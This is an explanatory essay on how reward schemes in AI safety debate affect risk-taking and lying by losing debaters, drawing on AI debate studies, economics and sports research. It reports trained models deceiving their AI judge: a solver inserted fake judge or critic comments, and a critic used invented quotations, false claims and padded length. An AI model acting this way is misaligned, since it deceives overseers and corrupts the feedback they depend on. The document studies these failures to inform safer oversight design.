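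The same project came close to testing how the payoff affects risk-taking. Arnesen and colleagues tried three rewards: the credence c, its logarithm, log c, and its log-odds, log(c/(1 − c)). Suppose a debater expects the judge to end at a credence of 20%, but can take a gamble that makes 5% and 35% equally likely. The average credence is the same, so a debater rewarded with the credence is indifferent. The gamble lowers the average logarithm from −1.61 to −2.02 and the average log-odds from −1.39 to −1.78, so a debater with either of those rewards should decline it. With log-odds, a debater at 80% would gain from a similar gamble between 65% and 95%. Log-odds therefore gives the leader a reason to take risks and the trailing debater a reason to avoid them, which is the reverse of the incentive under a win-or-lose objective.

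The model trained on log-odds won 42% of the time against the model trained on credence, and the one trained on the logarithm won 41%. But win rates cannot show whether the three models took different risks when they were losing. To find out, someone would have to compare what the models said in similar losing positions.

### A critic that stopped conceding

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model to play two debaters with different jobs, a solver that answered difficult mathematics problems and a critic that criticised the solutions. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge provides the reward, and reward hacking means exploiting the judge's errors.) A weaker Gemini model then voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in favour of its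 answer, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

Rewarding the critic with its share of eight votes gives the same average reward as a win-or-lose payoff decided by one vote, even though a share can fall between 0 and 1. If each vote goes to the critic with probability 25%, the average reward is 0.25 under both payoffs, and the extra votes only make the reward less noisy. Rewarding the critic only for winning a majority would be different, because this critic would get at least five of the eight votes less than 3% of the time.

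Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge. For example, it inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, and did so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers.

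The critic's behaviour in losing positions changed during training. Early on, it often conceded that a solution was correct, as its usual prompt told it to. Late in training, it rarely conceded and instead pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or quibbled about the wording of the problem. These objections occasionally won some votes but rarely a majority. The critic probably changed because conceding can be expected to win almost no votes, so any objection that might win one is better.

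When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic came to rely mainly on bluffs, such as invented quotations and false claims that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable, but the solver's replies also became more aggressive, with capital letters and accusations against the critic.

These bluffs fit the theory, but they do not show that the critic bluffed because it was losing. The weakened judge was easy to sway, so bluffing may have been the critic's best choice whether or not the solution was correct. Since the researchers have the correct answers, they could check whether the critic invents errors more often in correct solutions, where honest criticism is least likely to succeed, than in incorrect ones. It would do so if it were gambling strategically, but if bluffing were a trained habit,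 it would bluff about equally often in both.

Another result supports the 2018 argument that desperate debaters will be rarer if they can choose their own answers. When a prompt told the solver to give a wrong answer, it learned during training to ignore the prompt and solve the problem, and its peak accuracy was similar to a normally prompted solver's. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was the easier way to win. The critic cannot avoid a weak position this way, because it gains only when the judge votes against the solution.

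Debaters also exploit the judge when they are winning. In early tests without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They contrast their results with concurrent work in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also calls preventing this kind of exploitation an open challenge. A critic that wins almost every debate is rarely behind, so removing the incentive to gamble from behind would not stop it from exploiting the judge.

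### Committing to an answer

In the MNIST experiment in *AI safety via debate*, debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge. The experiment involved no language, but it shows how committing to an answer in advance limits late gambles. A liar that did not have to name a false digit beforehand won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The liar's success also depended on who moved last, as the table shows.

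| Pixels revealed | Liar's commitment | Liar moves first | Liar moves last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Names a digit in advance | 13.3% | 16.2% |
| 4 | None | 31.6% | 49.0% |
| 6 | Names a digit in advance | 9.6% | 12.6% |
| 6 | None | 18.5% | 32.6% |

Moving last gained the liar 17 percentage points with four pixels and 14 with six when it did not have to commit to a digit, but only about 3 when it did. Without commitment, the liar could see what the honest debater had revealed, then use the last pixel to suggest whichever wrong digit looked most plausible, instead of having to keep defending its original digit.

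Part of the overall difference comes from the rules for winning. With commitment, the judge compared only the two debaters' digits, while without it the correct digit had to beat all nine others. The liar was a search program that tried to win from the first move, so the figures measure how much flexibility helps a liar, but not whether a liar becomes bolder after falling behind.

In later experiments, a debater usually has to defend one answer throughout but can still save an argument for the end. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters write their last speeches at the same time, so neither can answer the other's. In Kenton and colleagues' two-turn debates, the critic always speaks last. A losing debater can therefore hold back a lie until its opponent can no longer reply.

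### Paying for errors in stated probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a payoff based on probabilities instead of a verdict. Brown-Cohen, Irving, Piliouras and three later collaborators designed it for long arguments whose flaws neither side can find. A *prover* answers a yes-or-no question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. An *estimator* states how likely each claim is to be true, without having to say which one is false.

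Each round begins with a claim to which the estimator has given a probability p. The prover says whether p is too low, too high or about right, and divides the claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives probabilities for those, and a random draw from these probabilities decides which of them count as true. That in turn decides whether the larger claim counts as true (an outcome of 1) or false (0). The prover then receives a multiple of

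- outcome − p, if it said that p was too low;
- p − outcome, if it said that p was too high;
- 0, if it said that p was about right.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims for the next round, where the stakes are higher. In the last round, the human judge decides the outcome directly. The prover also receives a small opening reward, which is larger on average when the estimator assigns a higher probability to the prover's answer. This gives the prover a reason to answer correctly.

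Saying that the estimator's probability p is too low is like paying p for a ticket that is worth 1 if the claim turns out true. The prover gains on average only if the claim is more likely to be true than the estimator said. Suppose the prover defends a false claim by dividing it into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that the whole claim is false and that each part has a 10% chance of being the false one. These statements are consistent, and the prover cannot expect to gain by betting on any part. In an ordinary debate, the opponent would have to find the false part.

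A prover that maximises its average payoff has no special reason to try a long shot when it is behind. Suppose it is 0.2 behind before the last round. The estimator puts the chance that the judge will accept a claim at 10%, but the prover knows that the chance is only 5%. Saying that 10% is too low gains 0.9 if the judge accepts the claim and loses 0.1 otherwise. This would lift the prover's total above zero one time in twenty, so a prover with a win-or-lose objective should try it. But it lowers the average total from −0.2 to −0.25. Saying that 10% is too high raises the average to −0.15, so a prover that maximises its average payoff should say that, even though it is then certain to finish below zero.

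If the claim's true chance were 15%, the prover would raise its average payoff by 0.05 by saying that 10% is too low, and it should say so whether it was ahead or behind. Long shots are therefore still worth taking when the estimator has underrated them. This holds only if training uses the total payoff. If developers rewarded the prover just for finishing above zero, the incentive to gamble would return.

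The protocol's guarantees are theoretical and hold on average. The payoffs reward correct answers over many questions, but they do not let the judge identify the correct side in every debate. An honest prover also needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion holds despite small changes in the probabilities of its parts. A mathematical proof may be unstable because every step matters, and the estimator can then defeat a correct proof by giving many steps slightly low probabilities. The 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability because the earlier one caused an error in the main theorem.

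### Debate training in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how a developer might argue that an AI system will not pursue actions that could lead to egregious harm. The argument relies on debate to prevent reward misspecification, or rewarding behaviour that the developers do not want. For example, if the payoff makes lying worthwhile in losing positions, a debater could learn to lie even if training worked as intended.

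The sketch focuses on low-stakes alignment, where a few misaligned actions cannot cause such harm by themselves. Rare desperate lies might be acceptable in that setting, but an average rate doesn't show where they occur. Suppose a debater lies in half of the debates it is losing. If it is losing 5% of all debates, it lies in 2.5% of them. But if it is losing 60% of debates on questions where the truth sounds implausible, which are the questions where the judge most needs help, it lies in 30% of those debates.

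## Payoff schemes that remove the reward for gambling

A losing debater can benefit from lying because a verdict treats heavy and narrow defeats alike. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggest penalizing heavy defeats more than narrow ones. The judge gives Alice a score *a* between −1 and 1, and Bob receives −*a*. A score near 1 means that Alice had much the better case, and a score near 0 means that the two cases were close. In an ordinary verdict, the judge can give only −1 or 1.

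Suppose honest argument would leave Alice at −0.3, while a gamble would take her to +0.2 or −1 with equal probability. If only the verdict counts, the gamble raises her chance of winning from zero to one half. Under the graded payoff, it lowers her average score from −0.3 to −0.4, so she should decline it. If the bad result were −0.8 instead of −1, the average would stay at −0.3 and she would be indifferent. The scheme therefore penalizes gambles that lower the average score, but only stops rewarding those that leave it unchanged. A debater that had already learned to gamble would have no reason to give up the second kind.

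### What a lie costs under a graded score

Under a binary verdict, a debater with a 10% chance of winning honestly gains from any lie that passes more than 10% of the time. Now suppose that an honest loss scores −0.3, a lie that passes scores +0.3 and an exposed lie scores −1. If the lie passes with probability q, it pays when

0.3q − (1 − q) > −0.3,

or when q is above 0.7/1.3, about 54%. Most of the desperate lies that were worth telling for the sake of a verdict are no longer worth telling.

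How well this works depends on the scores.

| Score for honest argument | Score if the lie passes | Score after exposure | How often the lie must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | +0.3 | −1 | 54% |
| −0.3 | +1 | −1 | 35% |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.5 | 25% |
| −0.9 | +0.3 | −1 | 8% |

The third row shows the effect of a lenient judge. In the last row, Alice is so far behind that she would score near the bottom of the scale even if she were honest. A graded score therefore deters the weakest debaters least, though they had the most reason to lie under a win-or-lose verdict. The judge could reserve the bottom of the scale for exposed lies. If no honest defeat scored below −0.5, even the weakest debater would need a 38% chance of getting away with a lie to gain from it.

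A graded score also lets the judge penalize a true argument he doesn't follow less than a lie he catches. Suppose Alice has a subtle but true argument, and the judge gives her +0.3 for it if he follows it and −0.4 if he doesn't. The argument is worth making if he follows it more than 14% of the time, while a lie still has to pass 54% of the time. The judge can't make this distinction with a verdict, because Alice loses either way. But he has to be able to tell a true argument he rejects from a lie. If he gave both −1, he would discourage subtle true arguments along with lies.

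### Why the pay has to be linear

No zero-sum payoff scheme with the same rules for both sides can penalize variance itself. The only such scheme that never rewards variance makes the payoff exactly proportional to the margin.

Let f(M) be the pay of a player whose margin is M. The opponent's margin is −M. If both players are under the same rules and their payoffs add up to zero, then

f(−M) = −f(M).

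A scheme never rewards variance if a coin toss between two margins, x and y, is never worth more than the margin halfway between them:

f((x + y)/2) ≥ (f(x) + f(y))/2.

This has to hold for the margins −x and −y too. Putting them into the inequality and replacing f(−x) with −f(x), and so on, gives

−f((x + y)/2) ≥ −(f(x) + f(y))/2.

Multiplying by −1 reverses the direction:

f((x + y)/2) ≤ (f(x) + f(y))/2.

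The two sides must therefore be equal, so the pay at every midpoint is the average of the pay at the two ends. If pay never falls as the margin grows, this makes f a straight line. The line passes through zero because f(0) = −f(0), so the pay is kM for some constant k.

Because one player's loss is the other's gain, a payoff curve that bends to punish gambles at a margin of −5 must bend the other way at +5 and reward them there. The log-odds reward that Arnesen and colleagues tried has this defect, since it makes the trailing debater cautious but encourages the leader to gamble.

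A logarithmic reward, log c, where c is the judge's credence in a debater's side, discourages both debaters from gambling with that credence. The proof that no zero-sum reward can do this does not apply, because the logarithmic reward is not zero-sum. The two debaters' rewards add up to −1.39 if the judge ends at 50% and to −2.41 if the judge ends at 90%, so their combined reward is highest when the judge is left undecided.

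### What the score should measure

The proof requires the reward to be proportional to the margin, but it doesn't define the margin in a debate. The judge's credence is not proportional to the strength of a case, even though it is the obvious number to ask for.

Let m be the merit of Alice's case relative to Bob's, and suppose the judge's credence in her answer is

1/(1 + e^(−m)).

At m = 0 the credence is 50%, and each extra point of merit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The curve is S-shaped, like the one for win probability in the theory section. A trailing debater is on the part that bends upwards, where more spread in merit raises the average credence.

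The next table compares a safe course with two gambles, each with two equally likely results. Both gambles lower the average merit.

| What the debater receives | Safe course: merit −2 | Gamble: −0.2 or −4.2 | Gamble: +0.2 or −6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if merit is above zero, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The judge's credence | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| The merit itself | −2 | −2.2 | −3 |

Payment by credence nearly doubles the debater's expected reward for the first gamble, even though a judge who ruled for the stronger case would never rule for that gamble. A graded payoff based on credence can therefore reward a long shot that a simple verdict would not.

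This example assumes that the judge doesn't account for the debaters' gambling. If she updated correctly and knew how debaters chose their arguments, then, as in the prosecutor example, no choice of true arguments could raise her average credence across all debates. A real judge is unlikely to meet both conditions.

One could convert credence back into merit by taking its log-odds, which are exactly m in this model. But the log-odds are about −4.6 at a credence of 1% and −9.2 at 0.01%, so that difference would count for more than the difference between 10% and 90%. Few judges, human or artificial, are accurate at credences that low.

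The conversion also changes which gambles count as fair. A gamble that leaves the average merit unchanged usually changes the average credence, and vice versa, so no scale is neutral towards both kinds of gamble. If a developer plans to act on the judge's credence, it may be reasonable to reward debaters for credence and accept some gambling by those who are far behind.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving and colleagues consider giving the second speaker extra points, like komi in Go. This would need smooth scores, and they say it is unclear how to ask judges for them. They add that noisy verdicts can act as smooth scores if there is enough noise.

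The same noise would weaken the reward for gambling. Suppose a debater can either lose by 1 point for certain or take a 50/50 gamble between winning by 0.5 and losing by 3.5. With a perfectly accurate judge, the gamble raises the chance of winning from zero to 50%. If the judge's impression of the margin contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the gamble raises the chance from 16% to 35%. If the standard deviation is 10, the gamble lowers the chance from 46.0% to 44.2%, because the chance of winning then rises almost linearly with the margin over this range, and the gamble's average margin is worse than the certain loss.

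But the debater learns very little from a judge that noisy. The difference between 46.0% and 44.2% equals two standard errors only after nearly 6,000 debates with the gamble and as many without it.

### Changes that leave the incentives alone

Some changes make a payoff look graded without changing the incentive to gamble. Suppose a judge model ends with a credence of 12% in Alice's answer and draws the verdict at random, so that Alice wins with probability 12%. A developer could skip the draw and give her a reward of 0.12. Her expected reward is the same after every possible transcript, so any gamble that was worth taking before is still worth taking. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic with its share of eight votes, which likewise left its incentive to gamble unchanged.

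Using the credence itself as the reward, instead of a verdict drawn at random with that probability, makes training less noisy. At a credence of 12%, a drawn verdict has a standard deviation of about 0.32, and it takes around a thousand draws to estimate the average to within 0.01. Using the credence gives that average immediately. This is a good reason to do it, but it removes only the luck in the verdict and leaves the debater's own luck, such as whether a bluff works, unchanged.

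The effect is different if the judge previously picked whichever side had a credence above 50%. Using the credence itself as the reward then changes the expected reward, and therefore the incentives. A developer has to know how the judge reached the earlier verdicts before claiming that a graded reward has reduced gambling.

Rewarding progress during the debate doesn't help either if the rewards cancel out. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that extra rewards never change which strategy is best if they equal the change in some measure of the current position, called a potential. Developers use this method, known as potential-based reward shaping, to give a learning system earlier feedback.

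Suppose a debater's reward after each speech is the change in the judge's credence, and the final verdict counts as a credence of 1 or 0. If the credence starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.2, the debater loses 0.3. If the debater then lies, they gain 0.8 if the lie passes and lose another 0.2 if it is exposed. The rewards add up to +0.5 for a win and −0.5 for a loss, regardless of how the credence changed during the debate. From 0.2, a lie that passes with probability q has an expected reward of 0.8q − 0.2(1 − q) = q − 0.2, and honest argument that wins with probability p has an expected reward of p − 0.2. Lying therefore has the higher expected reward if q is greater than p, as it did without the rewards after each speech.

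Two payoffs rank all gambles in the same order only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A win-or-lose payoff and a payoff proportional to the margin are not related in this way, so they rank some gambles differently.

A payoff scheme therefore cannot remove the incentive to gamble without changing some strategy's expected result. Two equally good players will still win half their contests against each other under any symmetric scheme, but whoever falls behind will win less often once gambling is no longer rewarded. In the earlier example, the player who expects to lose by 10 points wins 27% of the time with the gamble and 16% without it. Expected outcomes stay the same only if the new payoff matches the old one on average whatever the players do, or if nobody had a useful gamble. They stay nearly the same when cases are close, because the credence curve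 is within 2 percentage points of a straight line for merits between −1 and 1.

Removing the reward for gambling makes the judge's verdicts more accurate if the trailing debater usually has the wrong answer, but less accurate if that debater usually has the right one and can't convince the judge without gambling.

### Prizes for moderation and penalties for coming last

Economists have studied the same problem in companies that promote or reward whichever employee does best. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) models a contest in which people choose both how hard to work and how widely their results vary. In the only equilibrium, they take too much risk and put in little effort.

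Contestants put in less effort when luck dominates because effort then does less to change who wins. Suppose two contestants are equally good and their results each have a standard deviation of 1. If one of them raises their average by one unit, they win 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 10, the same improvement gives them only a 53% chance of winning, so they have little reason to make the effort.

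Hvide shows that giving the highest prize to the "most moderate" output can sustain low risk and high effort. He suggests this may help explain workplace norms that seem to promote mediocrity. It would be a strange rule for debate, because a decisive proof is not moderate and the judge should want to hear it.

In *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks*, Gilpatric (2009) keeps the prize for coming first and adds a penalty for coming last. Taking more risk makes a contestant more likely to finish either first or last, so the organiser can set the prize and the penalty to control effort and risk separately. The organiser may want to encourage risk, for example in a research contest where only the best result is useful.

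A winner-take-all prize isn't always right for research. Suzuki (2010) analyses prizes for an organiser who wants a problem solved as quickly as possible, and finds that winner-take-all can lead to too much risk and a slower solution, while milder competition can produce the right amount of risk.

Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016), in *Grind or Gamble?*, tested such penalties on 237 people in Copenhagen. They put the participants into groups of three and described the contest as firing an old cannon. A participant could move the cannon forward, which raised the average distance of the shot, or lengthen its barrel, which made both very long and very short shots more likely. Each option cost money, and its cost rose with the square of the amount chosen. Without any lengthening, a shot could land up to 50 units short of or beyond its average distance, and each unit of lengthening extended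 that range by one unit in both directions.

Each group played five rounds under each of four prize schemes. Each scheme paid out 360 Danish crowns in total, so three identical contestants would average 120 each. A contestant whose shots varied enormously would come first about half the time and last about half the time, so their winnings would average about halfway between the first and third prizes. Comparing that average with 120 shows roughly whether a scheme rewards more variable shots.

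| Prizes for first, second and third | Average prize from extreme spread | Predicted spread | Observed spread | Predicted effort | Observed effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 180 | 10 | 5.5 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 90 | 0 | 3.8 | 18 | 17.1 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 120 | 0 | 3.9 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 120 | 0 | 4.8 | 18 | 17.3 |

Participants bought significantly more spread under winner-take-all than under any other scheme. Punishing only the last contestant cut spending on spread without a significant loss of effort. But people responded to the schemes much less than the theory predicts. They kept buying spread even when it could only cost them money, though they bought less with experience. Those who did better on a test of careful reasoning also bought less, except under winner-take-all, where spread can be worth buying.

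Andersson and colleagues also found that the participants who worked hardest tended to buy the most spread, so an organiser who expelled the biggest risk-takers could lose the most productive contestants. Everyone in this experiment started level, so it shows how prizes affect risk-taking in general, not how they affect someone who has fallen behind.

A penalty for coming last discourages gambling only if there are at least three contestants, because in a debate between two, the loser always comes last. If a win is worth 1, a debater maximises its average payoff by maximising its chance of winning, whether a loss is worth −1 or −5, so the larger penalty does not change its best strategy. A developer could avoid this problem by having three or more debaters argue, or by penalising only the worst of a batch of arguments, but the judge would then have to rank more than two cases.

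### Pay in proportion to results

Research on pay also supports linear schemes. Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, model a worker who can track results and adjust their effort along the way. Under fairly strong assumptions, including a particular kind of risk aversion, the employer's best scheme is pay that rises linearly with total output. With a bonus for reaching a target, the worker would slacken once the target was safe or out of reach. Under linear pay, an extra unit of output earns the worker the same amount at any point. The worker in this model can't choose how much risk to take, so the result supports linear pay for a related reason but doesn't address gambling directly.

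In *Paying People to Lie*, Jensen (2003) argues against budget targets in companies. When the company sets a target, managers who get a bonus for meeting it have reason to understate what they can achieve. Near the end of the year, a manager who is just short may bring next year's sales forward, while one who is hopelessly short may push sales into next year to make that target easier. The second manager is much like a debater with no chance of winning, since neither loses anything by doing worse. Jensen recommends pay that rises in a straight line with results and doesn't depend on the target.

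Rugby union has tried a partial remedy. Many competitions give four league points for a win and one for a defeat by seven points or fewer. They also give a point for scoring at least four tries, the highest-scoring play.

Suppose a team is 5 points behind with a few minutes left. If it plays carefully, it wins 5% of the time and otherwise keeps the losing bonus. If it attacks recklessly, it wins 15% of the time and otherwise concedes again and loses by more than seven. If a win earns four league points and a loss earns none, the reckless attack is worth 0.6 league points on average and careful play 0.2. With the losing bonus, careful play is worth 1.15, and the attack would have to win more than 29% of the time to be better.

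The bonus does less to discourage gambling by a team that is 12 points behind, because that team now has a reason to gamble on getting within seven. The bonus adds a second threshold at a margin of −7 and keeps the one at zero.

Most of the evidence that teams respond to bonuses concerns tries. Lenten and Winchester (2015), in *Secondary Behavioural Incentives*, found that Super Rugby teams scored significantly more tries late in a match when one more would earn the bonus, but only when the result was probably settled. A European competition introduced bonuses in the 2003–04 season, which lets researchers compare matches before and after. The Conversation's *If you want to know how bonus schemes can come unstuck* reports that four-try performances became more likely, mainly for home teams, but calls the effects of the losing bonus "harder to isolate". According to *Bonus incentives and team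 effort levels*, the European evidence that try bonuses increase effort is qualified.

So professionals pursue secondary rewards when the main one is out of reach, which suggests that graded payoffs could work. But none of these studies shows that rewarding a narrow loss makes trailing teams more cautious.

The margin can also be useful information. Significance's *Will bonus points improve the Six Nations Championship?* concludes that carefully designed bonuses would rank teams by ability more accurately than wins and draws alone. Similarly, a developer might learn more from each debate if judges gave a graded score instead of a verdict, provided they can score reliably.

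### What a graded score costs

*AI safety via debate* notes one drawback, that the judge has to supply more information. Deciding which of two arguments is better is often easier than deciding by how much. It does little harm if one judge uses the whole scale and another stays between −0.2 and 0.2, since each can still reward debaters in proportion to merit. A bigger problem arises if judges avoid extreme scores, because they then give similar scores to bad and very bad cases. This gives the reward the same S shape as credence, so debaters who are far behind again have a reason to gamble.

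A graded score also gives leaders a new reason to lie. Suppose Alice is certain to win with a score of 0.6 and could raise it to 0.7 by exaggerating, at the risk of dropping to −1 if Bob exposes her. If only the verdict counts, she has nothing to gain. Under a graded score, exaggerating raises her expected score if it passes more than 94% of the time, and small exaggerations often will. A graded score therefore replaces some of the bold lies of losing debaters with small, safe lies, whether debaters are ahead or behind. Debaters can also raise their scores through style. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' early tests favoured long replies and might well have given them higher scores too.

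A debater rewarded by score may even give up wins, as a Go program that plays only for points may. Suppose a careful argument is certain to win with a score of 0.1, while a more ambitious case scores 1 with probability 40% and −0.4 otherwise. The ambitious case averages 0.16, so the debater should choose it, although it loses 60% of the time. If the developer uses only the winning answer, this payoff encourages the wrong choice in close debates that the debater was winning.

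Combining a large reward for winning with a smaller one for score, as KataGo does, limits this problem. A designer of debates would have to choose how much weight to give the score, and no experiment with language-model debaters has yet shown what that weight should be.

### Does debate have to be zero-sum?

The 2018 proposal is zero-sum, with a score of a for Alice and −a for Bob, so each debater still has an interest in exposing the other. Many other ways of discouraging gambles, such as rugby's losing bonus, don't preserve that incentive. Before any try bonuses, the two teams share four league points after a wide win and five after a narrow one, so a leader who eases off near the end can give the opponent a point without losing any of its own.

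Vojtěch Kovařík, who co-developed the model of debate with only true statements, argues that such changes are likely to break debate. In a passage quoted in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he imagines a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should point out the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but keep quiet if it makes both debaters lose.

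His numbers work if, for example, the debaters are evenly matched and the flaw raises the chance of winning to 55% whenever the judge is not confused. The debater then wins 49.5% of the time and confuses the judge 10% of the time. If confusion counts as a draw, worth half a win, the debater's expected score is 54.5%, up from the original 50%. If confusion counts as a loss, the expected score falls to 49.5%, so a penalty meant to discourage confusing arguments would have suppressed a true and important one.

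*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay by Abram Demski, reaches the opposite conclusion. In his version, the judge assesses each statement when it is made, assuming nobody will refute it. A debater gains 1 point for a refutation of the previous argument that seems decisive, and the debater who made that argument loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing earns nothing. The points add up over the debate, which ends at random or when nobody has more to say.

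In his example, someone asks how to spend $100. One system suggests a kitten. A second system objects that the person might have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for colleagues instead. The first replies that a friend could take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The second concedes. Each has refuted the other once, so both finish on −1.

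Because the points accumulate, a debater with −20 points faces the same choice as one with +20. Demski contrasts this with a zero-sum debate, where a dishonest player has to attack everything the honest player says, however slim the chance of winning. His scheme removes this desperation because the debater can lose more points at every turn.

The loss from a refutation has to be larger than the gain from a false reply because the debate might end before the opponent can answer. Suppose a false reply gains 1 point, the debate ends after each turn with probability 10%, and the opponent would refute the reply with probability r if the debate continued. Ignoring anything after that, if a refutation loses 1 point, the false reply gains 1 − 0.9r points on average, which is always positive. If a refutation loses 2 points, the average gain is 1 − 1.8r, which is positive only if r is below about 56%.

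The same calculation applies to true objections. An honest debater who expects a bogus answer to convince the judge more than 56% of the time should stay silent, because it would also lose 2 points whenever that answer succeeded. The penalty protects the truth only if false refutations are much harder to make than true ones. Demski's essay says they must be roughly twice as hard, and notes that some lies may be easy even if most are not.

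If every argument has a plausible false answer, the game resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can gain 1 point by making the other lose 2. A debater who doubts the opponent's honesty may do best to resign at once. Kovařík's worry applies most strongly in this case. Each refutation lowers the combined score by 1, so a model that played both sides and was rewarded for the combined score would learn never to object. Even if everything went well, debates would be very short because honest players have nothing to refute, and the model would get little practice at catching lies.

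Demski sees one advantage in dropping the zero-sum rule. Researchers could then punish deliberate deception directly, if they could detect it by looking inside a model. He thinks an ordinary debate, by contrast, needs one player to be dishonest. That claim seems too strong, since the original design lets both debaters give the same answer. But in experiments that assign one debater the wrong answer, a penalty for lying would fall mainly on that debater.

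After discussing the essay with a commenter, Demski called his analysis "pretty weird" and conceded that he had given little argument for preferring a non-zero-sum score. If a dishonest player can keep finding convincing replies, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one under any scoring rule.

In his scheme, the running total removes the desperation, and a zero-sum debate can use one too, as the prover-estimator protocol does. *AI safety via debate* suggests going further by having a fresh pair of agents compete at each step, with the judge choosing a winner from each pair. No agent then starts from a losing position, and the agent at step seven has no reason to defend a lie that another agent told at step two.

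Irving and colleagues point out that a beginner can count who won a game of Go but can't say which moves were mistakes. Scoring every step is difficult for a judge because it is closer to identifying mistakes than to counting who won.
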